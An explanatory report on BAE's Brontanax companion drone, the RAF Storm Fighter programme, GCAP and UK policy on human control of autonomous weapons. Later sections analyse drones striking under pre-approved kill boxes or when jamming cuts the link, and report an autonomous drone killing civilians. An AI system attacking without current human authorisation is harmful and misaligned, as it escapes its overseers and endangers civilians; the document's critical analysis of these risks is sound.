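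The same caution applies to BAE's best-known claim. Holmes said the company was aiming for 70–80% of a Typhoon's capabilities at 20–25% of the cost, according to The Aviationist's *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax, UK's First Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems reported the first figure as a share of the Typhoon's missions, which is easier to understand but different, because a drone might fly most kinds of mission and still do each less well. On BAE's figures, an air force could buy four or five drones for the price of one Typhoon, but they would not replace a Typhoon if they needed one nearby to direct them.

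### When it should fly

Brontanax will most likely make its first flight in the second half of 2027. Aerospace Testing International gave the fullest timetable in August 2026, reporting that BAE would switch on the aircraft's power by the end of September, carry out ground trials in the first half of 2027 and start flying from an RAF site in the second half. Shephard Media's *FIA 2026* (2026) also put the flight trials in the second half. Inside Unmanned Systems expected a first flight by the second quarter, but that would leave little time after the ground trials. BAE wants Brontanax to fly with a Typhoon by the end of 2027.

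Breaking Defense reported that Brontanax could join Steadfast Defender, a NATO exercise, "before the end of the year". This must mean 2027, because the same article puts the aircraft's first flight in that year and Inside Unmanned Systems puts the exercise then too. Mayhew called it an "opportunity", and neither BAE nor NATO appears to have confirmed a place. If Brontanax first flies in the autumn, BAE will have only weeks to prepare it for the exercise.

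BAE does not appear to have announced whether it met its September target for switching on the power. In November 2026, its *Brontanax* product page still mentioned no ground test or flight.

### Will anyone buy it?

The RAF's programme for a companion aircraft, Storm Fighter, has £300 million from the Defence Investment Plan. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, announced it on 16 July 2026, six days before BAE's unveiling. Streeting then said that the government would adopt Brontanax as its "operational concept demonstrator". This decision makes BAE the favourite but is not a production order, and Jennings expected several companies to compete (*RAF launches StormFighter CCA effort to become 'Europe's first sixth-generation air force'*, 2026).

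Jennings (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*, reports that a senior RAF official called £300 million "not an insignificant amount of investment". It would fund a serious test programme but not a fleet. In the Reuters report *UK's BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with 'Brontanax'*, Young estimated that each aircraft would cost around $25 million (about £19 million). At that price, £300 million would buy about 16 aircraft, with nothing left for development, weapons or spares. Streeting wants the drones operational by the end of the decade, so the government will have to find much more money soon.

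British commentators doubt that it will, as Inside Unmanned Systems reported, because Britain can barely pay for GCAP. They also remember Project Mosquito. The RAF started that project in 2020 to develop a loyal wingman, with Spirit AeroSystems and Northrop Grumman doing the work, and cancelled it in 2022. RAF officials suggested that they preferred something cheaper and quicker to develop. Thomas (2026) asked in a headline, *Will Storm Fighter suffer the same fate as Mosquito?*

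BAE says it did not wait for the government. It has spent several hundred million pounds of its own on Brontanax, a large sum for a company that spent a little over £400 million on all its self-funded research and development in 2025. "We've put our money where our mouth is," its chief executive, Charles Woodburn, told Young. The spending does not oblige the RAF to buy anything, but Woodburn hopes for a British order and for sales in Europe and the Middle East, where some countries have already shown interest. Storm Fighter has had a better start than Mosquito, which never got as far as a finished aircraft.

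In the 2010s BAE built an earlier uncrewed demonstrator, the stealthy Taranis, which first flew in Australia in 2013. BAE learned a lot from it about stealth and autonomous flight, but it did not lead to an aircraft in service. Brontanax, by contrast, should fly in British airspace. Holmes said this would be a national first for an autonomous aircraft of its size, and regulators are still working out with BAE how to allow it.

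BAE is also behind its competitors. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat is in flight testing and could be in Australian service by 2028, and several American companion drones have also flown. Airbus, BAE's partner in building the Typhoon, may be its most worrying rival. It has flown a version of the American Valkyrie drone in Europe and plans to team it with Typhoons by 2029, as the aviation news service AIN reported alongside Donald's *BAE Unveils Brontanax CCA* (2026). BAE claims better stealth than its competitors, and Brontanax seems likely to carry a wider range of weapons than the first American types. A Typhoon operator choosing today would have to weigh those potential advantages against the availability of aircraft that already fly.

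BAE's other selling point is that the aircraft is British, but the prototype uses an American engine from Williams, so the United States might have to approve some exports. BAE is working with Rolls-Royce on a British replacement from Rolls-Royce's Orpheus family. However, Aerospace Testing International cited reports that BAE had found the Rolls-Royce options too expensive.

### How firm is the link to GCAP?

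BAE has described Brontanax as a "stepping stone towards GCAP", according to The Aviationist, and Streeting called the mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft a bridge to the sixth-generation fighter. But BAE's formal release, *First British Designed Collaborative Combat Aircraft Unveiled*, does not mention GCAP or Tempest. It names the Typhoon and refers more vaguely to "future crewed aircraft". Jennings also reported from Farnborough that the RAF wants companions for the Typhoon and the F-35B first, and for the GCAP fighter later.

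The link between Brontanax and GCAP is therefore a British intention. The British investment plan sets out a "pathway" for companion aircraft under GCAP, and the shared fighter is supposed to direct drones, but neither the three governments nor Edgewing appears to have chosen Brontanax for the job. What BAE learns about commanding drones from a Typhoon could still be very useful to GCAP, even if Brontanax never flies with the new fighter. Brontanax should enter service about five years before the GCAP fighter, which would give the RAF time to find out which tasks pilots are willing to hand over.

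Japan and Italy could get companion aircraft from suppliers other than BAE. In December 2023 the American and Japanese defence ministries announced joint research on AI for uncrewed aircraft that could fly with Japan's next fighter. Italy's Leonardo has a joint venture with the Turkish drone maker Baykar, LBA Systems, which showed a drone, the Astore Levante, at Farnborough. Baykar also makes the Kızılelma, a jet-powered uncrewed fighter that first flew in 2022. If each country picks its own companion aircraft, GCAP pilots will have to command several types, and the partners will need to agree on common data links and on the orders a pilot can give.

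## Who would decide to use force?

Neither the three GCAP governments nor Edgewing appears to have published a rule on who may authorise an attack by the fighter or by the drones it directs. Britain has said the fighter will have a pilot when it enters service, and has a general policy on human involvement in weapons that use AI. BAE has described software that would stop and wait for a person before a strike, but the company's customers will decide which actions need a person's approval.

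### A pilot on board, at least at first

Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, told Parliament on 14 October 2024 that the core GCAP aircraft was "being designed to be crewed when it comes into service". His answer is in *Global Combat Air Programme* (2024) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. An MP later asked how long a crewed and an uncrewed version would each take. Maria Eagle, another defence minister, replied on 19 December that the ministry had made no separate estimates because it was concentrating on an aircraft that would "initially" be piloted and would use a lot of AI, according to Parallel Parliament. She expected AI to direct sensors, sort data and analyse combat situations faster, none of which involves firing a weapon.

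Having a pilot on board does not fully settle who would decide to use force. The pilot will be there to fire the fighter's own missiles, but could still hand an attack over to drones far ahead, as in BAE's kill-box scenario. Eagle's use of "initially" also leaves open the possibility of a later version without a pilot.

Eagle said that Britain regularly discussed these questions with Italy and Japan. Japan has told the United Nations that it has no plans to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons that lack meaningful human involvement. Italy has supported a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. Britain has argued that the existing laws of war are enough. All three positions would allow much less human control than having a pilot approve every shot, so the partners would still have to agree on a rule for the shared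 aircraft or let each air force apply its own.

### Britain's policy and its critics

Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A House of Lords committee examined the policy and published a critical report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The government's reply two months later, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), explained what the ministry's phrase meant.

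"Context-appropriate" means that the type and timing of human involvement depend on the weapon and the situation. The government said, for example, that a battle at sea or a high-speed defensive air system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. It did not say whether a fighter's companion drones could count as a high-speed defensive air system. Air combat is fast and often takes place far from civilians, so it would be easy to argue for more autonomy there.

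The government also interprets "human involvement" broadly, counting the judgements people make throughout a weapon's life, including when they test it, train its operators, set its limits and investigate what it did. A good argument for this is that an engineer with months to think may set a better limit than a pilot with seconds. But it means the government could say people were involved in an attack even if nobody approved that particular target.

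The Lords committee asked the government to define a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further help from an operator. The government refused because it feared that campaigners and other states would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, while Britain's adversaries ignored the rules. It also objected that the definition would cover a weapon with these capabilities even if its controls always prevented it from using them.

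The second objection has some merit, since the same drone could be under tight control on one mission and loose control on the next. But the refusal to give a definition makes another government assurance hard to test, because nobody outside the ministry can tell what it rules out. Forces News reported that James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them.

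The committee also called for a swift international agreement on autonomous weapons. The UK Government did not promise one in its reply, but it had joined other countries in asking a UN expert group to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding its legal form in advance. The group's mandate led up to a review conference in November 2026. A month before it, Uma Kumaran, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), said that Britain was working with partners at the UN on "practical risk-reduction measures", but did not mention a treaty.

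The government accepted much of the rest, agreeing that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine and that operators need proper training. The committee had also asked for proof that the legal reviews of new weapons, known as Article 36 reviews, would work for software that changes. The government replied that an update might need a new review if it materially altered the weapon. GCAP could therefore need many reviews, because its makers want to update its software quickly.

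The committee said it had not yet found the ministry as open as it claimed. The government accepted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel.

The UK Ministry of Defence set out more detailed rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, which it calls its principal policy framework for AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, defence organisations must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and a project's ethical risk determines what level of approval it needs. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, contrasts the "appropriate human oversight" in these rules with the "meaningful human control" in the 2022 policy. Oversight sounds weaker, because a person can watch a system without being able to control it, but Burges Salmon also lists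 meaningful human control among the requirements of JSP 936, so the difference in wording may not reflect a change of policy.

Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional, according to a June 2026 *Financial Times* interview with Al Carns, then armed forces minister. Carns said that he always insisted on having a person in the loop, but that the armed forces needed to be able to remove that person in some circumstances. The blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026) quotes the interview. Carns probably meant that human approval should be the rule, with exceptions in emergencies, although taken literally, he contradicted himself. Britain has since changed its prime minister and defence secretary, and it is unclear whether the new ministers share his view.

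Campaigners already considered the 2022 policy too loose. Drone Wars UK, which researches and campaigns against armed drones, called it "vague to the point of meaninglessness" in *Killing By Code*. That is a little harsh, since the government has listed the factors it would consider, such as the surroundings and the purpose of the attack. But it has not published a minimum that would apply in every case, which is what the critics want. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

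Nearly all of this criticism concerns British policy in general. The Lords committee examined AI in weapons across the armed forces, and its recommendations would apply equally to ships and ground vehicles. Drone Wars UK's work is more relevant to GCAP, because its list of British military AI programmes includes an "Intelligent Virtual Assistant" for Tempest and the RAF's companion drones. Inclusion on the list does not show that the assistant would choose targets, and BAE has described its virtual co-pilot mainly as a way to reduce the pilot's workload.

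### BAE's rule-checking software

BAE promises on its web page about companion aircraft that the aircraft will operate "with meaningful human command and control retained throughout". The phrase closely resembles the government's wording and is just as open to interpretation. Robert Merryweather, BAE's group technology director, gave a fuller account in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (10 September 2026).

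Merryweather argues that no single algorithm suits every kind of decision a military machine must make. Simple, near-instant reactions would prevent collisions and carry out urgent human commands. Tactical software would respond quickly to events, for example by moving one drone to better receive an unfamiliar radio signal and sending another to look. Slower planning software would keep revising the whole mission to account for fuel, sensor coverage and communications.

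A layer that Merryweather calls governance would sit above all of these. It would check every action proposed by any part of the software against fixed limits before a drone carried it out. The limits include the rules of engagement, the boundaries of the mission area and whether a person has given permission. The layer is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same answer. Engineers can test such a program much more thoroughly than one that has learned its behaviour from data.

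The essay opens with a team of drones that finds a target, plans a strike and then stops because "it knew the next decision wasn't its own to make". The software had reached an action that needed a person's permission, which it did not have, so it waited. The scene is an illustration, so it is evidence of what BAE wants to build, not of how well the software works.

BAE used a related design in the simulated Typhoon trial with QinetiQ. The company calls it a "double-goalkeeper" because two separate programs check that the drones obey the mission's rules. One may catch what the other misses. If each program wrongly allowed one forbidden action in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, about one in a million would get past both. This assumes that either program can block an action on its own, which BAE has not explicitly stated. The benefit would also disappear if both relied on the same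 faulty map or badly written rule.

Such programs are good at enforcing rules that a computer can check against a stored limit. They can stop a drone from leaving its area, firing without permission or firing after the permission has expired. Even these checks need correct data. If an enemy feeds a drone false satellite-navigation signals, the drone may be outside its area while the software calculates that it is inside.

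A rule-checker cannot verify that the drones have identified the target correctly. If the recognition software labels a lorry as a missile launcher, and launchers are permitted targets, the rule-checker will let the attack proceed. Engineers could reduce this risk by requiring two sensors to agree first, but the same decoy might fool both. The laws of war also require a commander to judge whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and a rule-checker cannot make that judgement from a list of coordinates and permissions.

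The customer's choice of rules matters as much as the software that enforces them. BAE is also developing an AI controller for groups of small drones, which would need direct human approval for any action beyond its "permission levels". If an air force included firing in those permissions, the drones could fire without further human approval, and the rule-checker would be working as intended. Steve Reeves, who then ran BAE's work on future air systems, seems to have recognised this in 2022, when he told Osborne that BAE needed a "mature conversation with customers" about making autonomy comply with their policies.

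### One mission, step by step

In Merryweather's main example, an operator sends drones to look for mobile air-defence systems that threaten an army brigade. The essay's account ends before the strike, so the last row of the table comes from the simulated Typhoon trial, in which the pilot authorised a second group of drones to attack.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides | Source |
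|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plans routes and divides up the work | The aim and the area | BAE Systems, Merryweather's essay |
| Identify | Detects a signal, sends a drone to confirm it visually | No approval described | BAE Systems, Merryweather's essay |
| Recommend | Chooses a route and a drone for the strike, estimates the chance of success | No approval described | BAE Systems, Merryweather's essay |
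| Authorise | Stops and waits | Whether to strike | BAE Systems, Merryweather's essay |
| Strike | Carries out the attack within the mission's rules | The pilot has already approved it | BAE Systems, account of the Typhoon trial |

The person makes the most important decision, but by then the software has found and identified the target and recommended how to attack it. An operator who sees only a symbol marked "air defence" and a high probability of success has little basis for refusing. A picture from the drone that went to look would give the operator much more information, if the link could transmit it. Merryweather does not specify what the operator would see.

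### If the enemy jams the link

A drone that needs human permission to act must have a working radio link, and an enemy would try early on to jam that link. Reeves told Osborne that BAE did not expect to have enough bandwidth for a person to control the drones at all times, and that the drones would have to follow set rules and refer back to a human before going beyond them. He was talking about two BAE concepts separate from Team Tempest, but one was a Hawk-sized jet that could carry Meteor missiles, much like Brontanax.

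BAE has since simulated a swarm of 60 drones that could continue its mission if jamming cut it off. The drones followed a method called Boids, which the computer scientist Craig Reynolds developed in 1986 to imitate flocks of birds. Each drone watches only its neighbours and adjusts its flight to theirs, so the group stays together without a leader or central controller. Each simulated drone ran the real flight and mission software. The operators gave broad commands, such as converging on a target or splitting up to avoid detection, and had to step in only when the swarm needed authorisation.

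During jamming, however, the operator may be unable to step in, and BAE's account of the swarm does not specify whether the drones would then attack. They could continue the mission by searching but holding their fire until the link returned, which would keep a human in the loop but might let the target escape. They could also continue it by attacking under a permission that someone had given earlier.

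The war in Ukraine shows why armed forces are tempted by the second option. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones there are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming interferes. As an example of the danger, Cole and Wilkinson describe how a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war.

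### If the approval comes first

With BAE's kill box, the pilot would approve attacks within an area in advance instead of approving a particular target. While the box was active, the drones would seem to meet the Lords committee's definition of fully autonomous weapons, because they could find, choose and attack a target without further help. The government would probably answer that the pilot had chosen the place and the moment, and that this was human involvement appropriate to the context. The definition that the committee requested from the government would therefore determine whether the drones counted as a weapon that ministers said Britain would never develop.

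People already approve some attacks in advance. A crew that launches a cruise missile at a bridge often can't call it back, and nobody approves the attack again just before impact, but a person chose the bridge as the target. With a kill box, the pilot chooses an area of sky and the software works out which aircraft in it are enemies. If an airliner strayed into the box, its safety would depend on the software identifying it correctly, unless the pilot noticed in time and could cancel the order.

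The longer a permission lasts, the worse this problem gets. Approving a kill box that lasts two minutes over an empty sea, with the pilot watching, is fairly close to approving individual targets. Permission given before take-off might be hours old when a drone uses it. BAE writes that its more capable drones can continue without further instruction "once a specific mission is set", but it does not make clear whether this includes firing. The rule-checker could at least cancel old permissions automatically, so an air force that used kill boxes would be wise to make them expire quickly.

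### If the pilot has only seconds

Human approval is also a weak safeguard if the person has no time to think. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, argues that supervision of fast autonomous weapons tends to become rubber-stamping, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there are reasons to doubt it. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, make a similar argument about systems that formally require a human in the loop. They blame poor incentives, political pressure and opaque software more than the technology itself.

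The most worrying recent case is an American strike on a school in Iran in 2026. According to Cole and Wilkinson, an algorithm reportedly identified the target from out-of-date information, and the people checking it failed to catch the error. Officials had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in days, when similar work had previously taken weeks or months. That figure comes from a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*.

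Those officials had days to work through a list of fixed sites and still missed the error. The comparison with a fighter pilot is imperfect, because a pilot faces only a few targets and they move. More time would help a pilot only if it came with independent information, such as a camera image to compare with the radar's label.

Chris Cole, who runs Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting would "inevitably mean more civilian casualties". That goes too far, because software that sorted the easy cases well could leave people more time for the doubtful ones. Pollard said for the ministry in February 2026 that AI can make information processing faster, more accurate and more consistent, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). Who is right about a given system depends on whether commanders use the time saved to check targets or to attack more of them.

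What the advice is about also matters. If software tells a pilot to turn away from a missile, obeying at once is usually sensible, since a false alarm does little harm and hesitation could be fatal. But if it wrongly identifies an unknown aircraft as hostile, a pilot who trusts it may kill people who were no threat.

BAE is testing one partial remedy on submarine software. The display shows sonar operators the range of likely distances to another vessel instead of a single figure, so they can see how uncertain the software is. Former submariners who tried it said they could interpret the data faster. A cockpit display could similarly show how uncertain the software is about an aircraft's identity, though a pilot under attack would have far less time to study it than a submariner does.
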